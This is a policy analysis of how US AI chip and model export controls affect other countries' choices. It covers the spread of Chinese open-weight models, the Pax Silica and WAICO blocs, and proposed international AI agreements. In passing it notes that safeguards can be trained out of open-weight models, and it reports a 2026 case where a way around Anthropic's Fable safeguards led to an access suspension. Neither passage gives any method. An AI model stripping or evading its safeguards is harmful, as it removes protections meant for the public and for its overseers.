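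Chinese credit has become scarcer too. According to Boston University's database of Chinese loans to Africa, lending fell from more than $28 billion in 2016 to less than $5 billion in 2023. Little of it ever went to computing, but the fall matters because cheap finance was a large part of Huawei's appeal. A government that could borrow from China for a data centre in 2019 may now have to pay for one without a Chinese loan.

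Egypt is the African country where denial is most likely to have played a part. It needs an American licence for advanced chips, and Huawei offered Ascend chips there in August 2026, which is consistent with licences creating openings for Chinese suppliers. But Huawei had already opened a cloud region in Cairo in 2024, and Cassava's plans for Nvidia chips also included Egypt. One offer is not enough to separate the effect of the licence from that of Huawei's earlier presence, and it is not evidence that Egypt decided to buy the chips.

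African governments' plans focus mostly on gaining more of the resources needed for AI. The African Union's AI strategy, which member states endorsed in July 2024, treats shortages of data, computing power, skills and electricity as the main obstacles and seeks partners to help address them. Kenya's strategy of March 2025 also emphasizes local infrastructure and control over data. Ordinary Africans seem no more eager than their governments to pick a side. In Afrobarometer surveys in 34 countries between 2019 and 2021, 63% of respondents saw China's influence as positive and 60% said the same of American influence.

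Price and suppliers' lack of interest best explain African choices about AI chips. Much of Huawei's lead in networks and government data centres comes from infrastructure it built before 2022. The denial of chips is a plausible cause of these choices only in Egypt and the embargoed states. Elsewhere on the continent, Washington can put little pressure on governments by withholding chips they could not have afforded or powered. Whoever offers those governments computing power together with electricity and credit will have far more influence.

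## Do countries adopt Chinese open-weight models because American models are withheld?

A government that cannot buy enough AI chips can still download an AI model. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their most capable models, and developers in many countries build on them. Most of these developers could also have used American models, so being refused access explains little of the spread of Chinese ones. Refused access probably matters more in the few countries where American companies offer no service, such as Russia and Cuba.

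### What a downloaded model still needs

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall a model's weights after their release. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious one, because a model is useless without a machine that can hold it in memory.

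Countries short of chips can use Chinese models for a few important purposes but cannot offer them to everyone. A model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a good laptop can hold it. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they fill about 1,000 gigabytes, roughly the memory of eight Nvidia H200s. One server of that size might be enough for a ministry, but a public service for millions of people would need thousands of chips.

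Free downloads reduce d, the earlier model's penalty for staying neutral. A state that can download a Chinese model loses less when it is cut off from American ones, and it need not promise Beijing anything in return. American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, have the same effect.

### What the download figures count

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads made between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. It counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. Its main comparisons also excluded models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses.

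In the last year of the data, Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers' for 15.8%, the first time China had led. But more than half of downloads were of models from unaffiliated individuals and international online groups, many of whom adapt companies' models or repackage them for smaller machines. China's small lead is therefore weak evidence of whose technology people were using.

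These figures also sort models by the developer's country, not the user's. A download of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, could come from Nairobi, Shanghai or San Francisco. Open-weight models are also the smaller part of the market. Nagle and Yue, cited by Longpre and colleagues, found that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

Chinese developers have since pulled further ahead. Hugging Face reported in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). This count is probably looser than Longpre and colleagues', since it gives Qwen more downloads in six months than they found for all models in five years. But Qwen's sevenfold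 lead over Google is too large for counting methods alone to explain.

Chinese media also often cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. It measures use in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. From 5 to 11 October 2026, Chinese models on OpenRouter processed 86.7 trillion tokens and American models processed 19 trillion, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). Longpre and colleagues had considered OpenRouter but rejected it because its users and models are a limited selection and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. For example, the figures exclude a bank's use of GPT or Claude if it buys access directly from the developer.

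### Countries with and without American services

Some American companies refuse customers without an order from Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, do not offer their services in China, Russia or Iran. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore cannot use Claude, although a Singaporean-owned company there can.

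If such refusals push people toward Chinese models, those models should be most popular where American services are missing. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share by country, using anonymised data from Microsoft's own products and adjusting for differences in devices, internet access and population. The estimated share was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but low in North America and Europe and minimal in Israel and South Korea.

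The pattern fits the theory, but the Chinese figure doesn't count as evidence, because the Chinese government itself blocks ChatGPT. The other figures are hard to interpret because they are shares. Suppose 100 people in a country use AI, of whom 80 use American services, 8 use DeepSeek and 12 use something else. If the American services become unavailable and their customers stop using AI, DeepSeek's share rises from 8% to 40% without it gaining any users. Something like this may have happened in Belarus and Cuba, since ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes that few people there use AI.

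DeepSeek probably gained some users in these countries because American services were unavailable. But their governments were on bad terms with Washington long before DeepSeek existed, so its use there is not evidence that withholding technology changes a country's alignment. The data also seem to reflect mainly use of DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on the company's own servers, rather than of downloaded weights.

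African countries are a better test because OpenAI offers ChatGPT in most of them. Yet Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. The withholding of American models cannot explain that difference, although many people may be unable to use a service that requires a credit card, even where it is legally available.

South Korea is an even clearer case. It was in the favoured group under the AI Diffusion Rule and has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States, yet its developers have moved quickly to Chinese models. Of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face from January to August 2026, 49.3% were built on Chinese models and 35.9% on American ones, according to a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025, according to *Chinese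 AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), also in Global Times. The study counts a hobbyist's experiment the same as a widely used product, so it can't show how much South Koreans use these models. But it shows that developers with full access to American technology often start from a Chinese model.

### Price, phones and the freedom to modify

In South Korea, ordinary users rarely use DeepSeek while developers build on Qwen, probably because the two groups want different things. Chatbot users want one that is good, cheap and already on their phone. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and Microsoft says that Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it in Africa through partnerships with telecoms operators. ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek tended to be popular where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers.

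American restrictions may have played an indirect part here. Google has not been able to put its apps on new Huawei phones since the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, so Huawei had no commitment to Google when it chose a default chatbot. However, other Chinese phone makers still have access to Google's apps, so the blacklisting cannot be the whole explanation.

American models have also benefited from better language skills, so language does not always favour China. South Korea's use of AI grew faster than any other country's in late 2025, which Microsoft attributes partly to models' improved Korean. On the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) draws a similar connection between language and adoption in Japan.

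A developer who wants to modify a model, or keep patient records on a hospital's own machines, needs the weights. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. They withhold these weights from a start-up in Ohio as much as from one in Nairobi. An interviewee in the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026) said that African users were choosing between Llama, Chinese models and small African ones such as InkubaLM. Llama's inclusion suggests that American companies could win back many of these users by publishing better models.

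The same reasoning makes it risky for the United States to restrict its own open models. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy site, argued that this would redirect other countries to Chinese models without slowing China. Of the restrictions Washington might place on AI models, this one seems the most likely to help Chinese developers abroad, because it would remove their closest competitors.

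### Why AI Singapore chose Qwen

AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, launched a project called SEA-LION in 2023 to build models for Southeast Asian languages. Computer Weekly explains that models such as GPT-4 and Llama did well in English but often struggled with the region's less widely written languages. For the third version, described in the paper *SEA-LION*, AI Singapore adapted two American models, Llama and Gemma.

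In November 2025 AI Singapore released a model based on Qwen3-32B. Alibaba had trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages and dialects, and added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text for the project, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). AI Singapore supplied regional data and evaluated the new model, which ranked first among open models with under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages. An outside test would be more convincing, because AI Singapore helped build the model it evaluated.

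Nobody had refused AI Singapore an American model, and it had already used two and could have adapted newer ones. Earlier that year, the planned chip caps had given Singapore a reason to worry about American supply, but adopting Qwen would not have brought it more chips. The simplest explanation is that Qwen was a better starting point for these languages and came with Alibaba's help. Alibaba gained publicity from the project, which Alibaba Cloud advertised in *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025).

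AI Singapore has since built another version on a newer Qwen model, again with money from the state's National Research Foundation, according to its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. But Sharma (2026) observes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have mixed American and Chinese base models to avoid depending on either country.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

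The American companies' own limits on who could use their models were published in advance, but on 12 June 2026 the US government imposed one without warning. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

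The order was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says export controls had never before been applied to AI models and access to them in this way. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

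The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and access returned the next day. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. But Anthropic had also added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, so the government may have lifted the order because it got the safeguards it wanted.

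European politicians reacted angrily. Renew Europe, a liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned the decision and demanded more investment in European research and computing (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026, *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models*). A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that a long-feared "kill switch" had become real.

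But European leaders also asked for more access to American models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called for cooperation (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*) and made the same case for Europe as she had against the chip caps. At the G7 summit on 17 June, President Macron of France discussed with other leaders and technology executives how "trusted partners" could use the most advanced models (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*).

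Macron's proposal is some evidence that denying access can bring countries into an agreement, because France asked for a status that would restore the access it had lost. But Washington had not published any terms for such a status that France could accept. Mayer Brown reports that the Commerce Department did authorise release to specific trusted partners before it lifted the controls.

In India, the debate was mostly about self-sufficiency. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to adopt open-source models. The Indian government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). The open-source models could well be Chinese, but India's government has disputes with China and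 reason to be wary of depending on it.

### Did anyone change supplier?

No government is publicly known to have replaced an American model with a Chinese one because of the June order. This is weak evidence that such orders are harmless, because the order lasted less than three weeks and government purchases usually take months. Customers also had little need for a Chinese substitute, since they could switch to Anthropic's older models or to OpenAI's.

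The OpenRouter figures are better evidence of timing than of market share. Chu reported that the week of 5 October was the 24th in a row in which Chinese models had processed more tokens on OpenRouter than American models did. The run must have begun around the end of April, more than six weeks before the order, so the order did not create China's lead, though it may have added to it.

A longer withdrawal could have a larger effect today, because customers have a better alternative to download than they had in June, if they can find the chips to run it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, less than four weeks after Fable and Mythos returned. According to Sharma, independent measures place Kimi K3 within one generation of the best American models.

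Foreign customers also have little way of judging how likely another withdrawal is. In late June, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations. The risk consultancy RANE warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such limits could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals. The administration reportedly finalised a framework for advanced models in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is unclear which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

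A government that cannot estimate its risk of being cut off later may prepare as if it will be. The reactions in Europe and India suggest it would first try to build its own alternative.

### Does using a Chinese model create dependence on China?

Whether China could cut off foreign users of its models depends on where the models run. Beijing could order DeepSeek to block foreigners from its chatbot, or Alibaba to stop selling them access to Qwen on its servers, but a ministry that runs Qwen on its own machines could keep using it.

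Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that dependence can still grow. She compares open-weight models to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to poorer countries. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it later split a contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Sharma thinks free weights likewise bring in customers for Chinese cloud services, chips and training courses. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract cloud customers, and Huawei launched an Arabic language model with its cloud region in Egypt. She thinks users will also need the supplier's next release, because a model that nobody improves soon falls behind.

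The comparison with telecoms equipment is a useful warning, but so far there is little evidence of dependence. Removing Chinese telecoms equipment from rural American networks will cost nearly $5 billion, while AI Singapore switched from American models to a Chinese one between two versions of SEA-LION. It could switch back by training another base model on the regional data it has collected. Sharma herself calls today's dependence shallow and says moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Huawei's shortage of chips also limits how much hardware China can sell along with its models.

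She suggests watching whether developers keep mixing Chinese and American base models. If they stop, and their software and engineers' skills come to fit only Chinese models, switching will become expensive. Beijing would then gain leverage by threatening to withhold the next release. It is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models. Such controls would not affect copies people already have.

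For now, a country that builds on Chinese models may have more to fear from Washington. According to Sharma, the Trump administration has considered trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. More than 230 companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, have warned against broad restrictions on open models. If the administration goes ahead, a foreign company that runs a Chinese model on an American cloud may have to stop. It could move the model to its own machines if it had enough chips, but many companies would have to switch models or rent from a provider outside American control, possibly a Chinese one.

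## Have outsiders joined American-led agreements, Chinese-led ones or both?

A government that builds on a Chinese model can still buy Nvidia chips and change models later. Joining an organisation is a more public choice. The United States launched Pax Silica, its organisation for AI, in December 2025, and China founded its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2026. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) describes them as competing world orders. Their memberships barely overlap, which suggests rival blocs, but the members' sources of chips weaken that evidence.

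### What Pax Silica's members sign

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. They want a safer AI supply chain, from minerals and electricity to chips and models. The text, printed in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, commits them to cooperate on investment security and on protecting sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". It sets up no inspectors or penalties, and Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called it non-binding.

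In the declaration, the signatories also offer to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. In Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025), the computing professor Atreyi Kankanhalli listed access to the latest AI technology among the benefits Singapore could expect. Carnegie Endowment (2026), in an analysis of what India could gain, noted that some commentators called the group a club whose members could control the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain.

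However, American decisions on chip licences have not matched membership. Singapore was a founding signatory, yet in November 2026 Washington began to require licences for advanced chips going there. Saudi Arabia has not signed, but its AI company Humain and the UAE's G42 won approval for the same number of chips on the same day. The UAE signed in January 2026 and got its exemption in July, but American officials gave other reasons for it. No published rule grants more chips to countries that sign, though a government might hope that signing will help it get them.

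Pax Silica grew quickly in 2026. India joined in February, the Philippines in April, and the European Union and several Latin American countries in late June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. India and the European Commission had protested against the planned chip caps of 2025, but Washington dropped the caps long before India or the EU joined, so the caps cannot have pushed them to join.

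The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 23 June, while an American order was keeping Europeans from using Anthropic's two best models. The order did not cause the EU to sign, since accession talks had already begun, but anger in Brussels did not stop it from signing. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says joining will help the EU's own "tech sovereignty", and also mentions a new plan to strengthen European chip supply. The EU was apparently cooperating with the United States while also protecting itself against it.

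Washington may also have made the text easier to sign. A version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on a Lithuanian government website omits the original's references to President Trump and "entities of concern". It also replaces "coercive dependencies" with "excessive dependencies" and no longer describes overcapacity as "state-backed". It is unclear which governments signed this version. In the earlier model, milder wording raises J, the value of membership, by making the promises less demanding. It also makes a signature weaker evidence of how a government will treat Chinese suppliers.

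In June, 35 countries signed a separate American text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in which they said they would expand access to computing power and favour regulation that promotes growth and innovation. An agreement to limit the most capable AI systems would require nearly the opposite. Countries that have aligned with the United States on AI are therefore no closer to accepting such limits, and a few may have moved further away.

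Members of Pax Silica have received little so far. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible outcomes after its second summit. The exceptions included a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to modernise customs and shipping in Panama. He warned that failing to show partners clear benefits would undercut the effort.

### What China offers

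China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and others, including Vietnam, Iran and Brunei, followed within weeks, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members. WAICO is outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reported.

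On paper, WAICO is the more formal of the two bodies. It is based on an intergovernmental agreement and has a decision-making council and a secretariat in Shanghai. But it was barely operating by late 2026. In November, China became the first founding member to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The other members had signed the agreement but not yet approved it.

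WAICO's main purpose is what Chinese officials call capacity building, meaning training, joint research and help using AI. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, it is also supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage open-source development. Any state can join. Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026) reports that at the launch China promised 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and wider access to its AI-based weather warning system.

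The training offer is small. Even if only the 36 countries that had joined China by August received places, each would get about 28 a year. China has few Huawei chips to spare and has not publicly promised any. Kazakhstan's published summary of the agreement mentions no commitments on data sharing, computing power, procurement or controlled technology, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

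A government therefore gives up little by signing and gains some training, goodwill in Beijing and a say in an organisation that may matter later. Academics quoted in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* disagree about how far WAICO will extend China's influence. The obvious comparison is the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, but that came with large loans, and WAICO has so far announced nothing similar.

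### Members and their suppliers

The table covers thirteen countries for which Washington has refused chip exports, required licences or planned caps. The last column is a rough judgement because nobody publishes national figures that cover every supplier of AI models.

| Country | US limits on advanced chips | Pax Silica | WAICO | Main AI chips | Main AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Effectively banned since 2022 | No | Yes | Nvidia, through third countries | Russian and Chinese |
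| Kazakhstan | Licence since 2023 | Yes | Yes | Nvidia | American |
| Vietnam | Licence since 2023 | No | Yes | Nvidia | American |
| Egypt | Licence since 2023 | No | No | Nvidia planned; Huawei has bid | American |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence since 2023 | No | No | Nvidia and AMD | American and Saudi; some DeepSeek |
| UAE | Licence since 2023, waived for approved users in 2026 | Yes | No | Nvidia | American and Emirati |
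| Brazil | Licence since November 2026 | No | Yes | Nvidia; talks with Huawei | American |
| Indonesia | Licence since November 2026 | No | Yes | Nvidia | American |
| Malaysia | Licence since November 2026 | No | Yes | Nvidia; Huawei considered for a state system | American; some DeepSeek |
| Singapore | Licence since November 2026 | Yes | Invited | Nvidia | American; Qwen for the national project |
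| Thailand | Licence since November 2026 | No | No | Nvidia | American and Chinese |
| India | Cap planned in 2025, then dropped | Yes | No | Nvidia | American and Indian |
| Kenya | Cap planned in 2025, then dropped | No | Yes | Very few, mostly Nvidia | American; some DeepSeek |

Three of the thirteen countries have signed only the American declaration, six have signed only the Chinese agreement, and three have signed neither. Kazakhstan has signed both. None of the six that signed only the Chinese agreement is known to get most of its advanced chips from China. WAICO has begun to provide the institutions of a rival bloc, but American companies still provide most of the technology.

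The full membership lists give more support to the view that denial drives countries to China. By August, 36 countries had joined China in WAICO. Going by the country groups in American export law, about half of them already needed a US licence for advanced chips when they signed. Among Pax Silica's foreign signatories, only Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE needed one when they signed.

Half of the members faced a US licence requirement, but Russia, Iran, Cuba, Belarus and several others were under American sanctions or arms embargoes for reasons unrelated to AI, and would very likely have joined a Chinese organisation anyway. The other half, including Kenya, South Africa and Serbia, faced no licence requirement. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia also faced none when they signed in July, four months before Washington extended it to them.

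Washington's November rule fits the official explanation, the diversion of chips to China, better than it fits retaliation for signing. The rule also covered Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, and Thailand, which belongs to neither body.

Other groupings divide these countries differently. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a forum of large emerging economies, called for the UN to lead on governing AI. Of its ten confirmed members, seven have since signed the WAICO agreement, India and the UAE have joined Pax Silica, and Egypt has joined neither. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Many American allies voted with China, and some of them signed Pax Silica a few months later.

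### Pressure to choose one side

Kazakhstan's double membership alarmed the State Department. In August 2026 Reuters obtained the department's draft letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement (Taipei Times, 2026). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the letter said, and countries could not belong to both Pax Silica and initiatives whose expectations conflicted with it. It did not name China. The department would not comment on the draft and is not publicly known to have sent it.

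This would be an exclusivity clause, which the earlier model suggests should work on a country with a weak alternative. Kazakhstan's alternative is weak for AI chips, but the reported letter threatens to exclude countries from Pax Silica, not to refuse them chips. So far, excluded countries would lose little more than some investment opportunities. Washington could also threaten Kazakhstan's chip licences, but that would risk its relations with a country that mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American civilian reactor operators received.

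Kazakhstan, which borders both Russia and China, refuses to choose a side, and its official "multi-vector" foreign policy amounts to hedging. It hopes that Pax Silica will help it process its minerals at home and attract finance for infrastructure, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*. Taking part in a Chinese training programme would not obviously interfere with running a uranium plant. Jacob Helberg, the American official responsible for Pax Silica, had said in January that minerals were less sensitive than semiconductor manufacturing.

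Other governments also reject the choice. Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating economics minister, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica. Singapore's digital minister told parliament on 9 September, weeks after the draft letter became public, that the country had been invited to join WAICO and was considering it (MDDI, 2026). Some lists already show Singapore as a WAICO member, but no official announcement is publicly known. If Singapore, one of Pax Silica's seven founders, does join, it will have done so despite the warning.

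Southeast Asian governments might resist American terms better if they negotiated together. They have no joint position on either body, and several made their own arrangements with Washington on critical minerals before a regional digital agreement was ready, as Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026) points out. This makes it easier for Washington to press each government separately, but one country's refusal also doesn't commit the others.

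### Does pressure make China more willing to negotiate?

China is the largest outsider, and the only country besides the United States without which an agreement to limit the most capable AI systems would fail. Withholding chips from Brazil or Malaysia could at most affect which side they take, while withholding them from China could make it more or less likely to accept limits at all.

The case for pressure starts with China's desire to have some of the restrictions lifted. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. That request is stronger evidence than any interest in Nvidia's H200, because memory is Huawei's most serious shortage. The two governments have also bargained over export controls before. When Washington extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies in September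 2025, Beijing responded with controls on rare earths, and a month later both agreed to suspend their measures for a year.

Pressure can bring about an agreement only if signing would end the pressure. Suppose the chip controls do China 3 units of harm and a limit on its own AI systems would do 2. China gains 1 by signing if Washington lifts the controls in return, but loses 2 if they stay in place, however harsh they are. If China thinks there is a probability p that the controls will soon return, it values their removal at 3(1 − p), which is more than 2 only when p is below one third. Washington's reversals over Nvidia's H20 chip give Beijing reason to estimate p higher than that.

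American policy has mostly not met this condition. Officials who want to slow China's AI industry have no reason to give up the controls in exchange for a promise. The Trump administration was willing to relax them for H200s, but in return it got a 25% share of the sales revenue. It is not publicly known to have offered chips, memory or chipmaking tools in return for a limit on Chinese AI systems.

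The opposing argument is that the controls make any American proposal look like an attempt to keep China behind. Chinese officials have linked the controls to AI governance for years. In October 2023, a day after Washington announced tighter chip rules, President Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold back other countries' AI. When Li Qiang proposed WAICO, he listed a shortage of chips among the obstacles to AI development and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. According to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, Chinese commentators contrast the new organisation with American controls on chips and model weights, which they see as an attempt to preserve US hegemony.

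Such statements also promote a Chinese-led organisation, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private. But Chinese experts who favour cooperation have made a related complaint. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between China and America were harming efforts to manage AI risks together. She had less reason to exaggerate than a government spokesman, since she was arguing for more contact with American scientists.

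China's position on nuclear weapons suggests how it might respond to limits on AI while it is behind. It has repeatedly refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on reducing nuclear arsenals, arguing that its own is far smaller. A freeze on each country's computing power at current levels would meet the same objection, because it would preserve the American lead, and tighter chip controls would widen that lead. An equal ceiling on the largest training runs should be easier for Beijing to accept, since it would constrain the United States first. Whether withholding technology makes China more willing to sign an agreement may depend on which kind of limit Washington proposes.

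China has suspended talks on one security problem to protest about another. In November 2023 it held rare consultations with the United States on arms control and nuclear proliferation. On 17 July 2024 its foreign ministry announced that it had suspended them, saying that continued American arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, had badly damaged the political atmosphere for such talks. A dispute unrelated to AI could interrupt an AI agreement in the same way. The episode is only indirect evidence about chip restrictions, however, because Taiwan matters more to Beijing than almost anything else.

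The chip controls haven't stopped China from discussing AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit in November 2023, two weeks after the tightening that preceded Xi's initiative. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for talks on AI. The Chinese side used them to object to American restrictions, and no second round under President Biden is publicly known. But in November 2024, four months after the arms-control suspension, Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The channel for AI incidents and the statement on military decisions followed in the autumn of 2026, when Washington was letting China buy H200 chips but still not the best American ones.

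Neither argument fits this record well. If the controls had made China see all cooperation as containment, it would probably have refused these talks or demanded relief before attending. If they had made China eager to bargain, it should have offered larger concessions by now. China has not accepted limits on how it trains its models or foreign inspections of its data centres, and neither has the United States. The two governments may have agreed only to what restricted them least, which they could have done without any chip controls.

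## How could an AI agreement withhold technology without losing the states it needs?

Researchers have drafted agreements that would limit how countries develop AI. Three of these drafts make a country's access to technology depend on membership. They differ mainly in who would join first: the United States and its allies, any countries that meet a common standard, or the United States and China together.

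### Three ways to tie access to membership

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and stop non-members from building dangerous systems. Most countries willing to accept these terms could join. O'Keefe concedes that China could seriously weaken the agreement if it built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. Huawei has few chips to export in 2026, so the agreement would face little competition now, but it might face much more by 2030.

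*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting minimum safety standards. The plan is modeled on aviation, where the US government can ban the airlines of countries whose safety oversight falls short. Certified countries would refuse goods that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips.

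One version would make enforcing these bans a condition of certification. Countries usually prefer to let others punish outsiders, but here a country that kept trading with outsiders would risk losing its certification and becoming an outsider itself. However, if an important market left, others might follow to keep trading with it. China is probably large enough to have that effect.

The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China in charge, each with a veto. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used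 for its V3 model. Inspectors would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Brazil's planned supercomputer would far exceed that limit.

| Proposal | What members receive | What non-members lose | If China stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Chips; for poorer members, a choice of benefits such as cheap access to models, reserved computing time, training or cash | Chips, large amounts of cloud computing, and the weights of high-risk models | Works while China has few chips to export |
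| Trager and colleagues | Trade with other certified countries; help with monitoring local companies | Sales of products that rely on their AI; possibly chips | Chinese exporters lose sales, but China's main trading partners probably have less reason to join |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, with approval as the normal outcome; chipmaking tools only if Washington and Beijing both agree | Chips and chipmaking tools, but not rented computing at first | The agreement cannot work |

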